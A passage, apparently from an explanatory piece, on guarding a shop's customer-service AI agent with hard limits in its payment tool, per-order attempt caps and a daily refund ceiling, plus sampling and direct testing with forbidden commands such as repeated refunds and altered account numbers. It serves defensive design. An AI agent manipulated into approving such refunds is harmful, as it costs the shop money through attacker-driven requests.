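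| Repeated attempts cannot cause unlimited losses | The tool stops at a fixed number of attempts per order and a fixed total per day | An attacker may use up the daily total |

Such rules suit actions that the shop can define exactly and must almost never allow, especially if the actions are irreversible or a customer can profit from causing them. The rules hold whatever the customer writes and whichever model is running. If the payment tool has a daily limit of €2,000, an attacker cannot take more than that through it in a day, even if the agent approves every request.

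The shop still needs sampling for clauses that depend on judgement, such as whether the agent correctly decides that an item is faulty, how often it escalates, and whether its replies are clear. No simple rule can check these, but the shop can tolerate occasional errors, so a few thousand runs are enough.

The rules also need testing, and the tester can do this without waiting for the agent to break one. A test program can send forbidden commands directly to the payment tool, including repeated refunds, requests with altered account numbers and requests after the deadline. If the tool accepts any of them, the shop has found a fault that millions of ordinary sessions might never have revealed.
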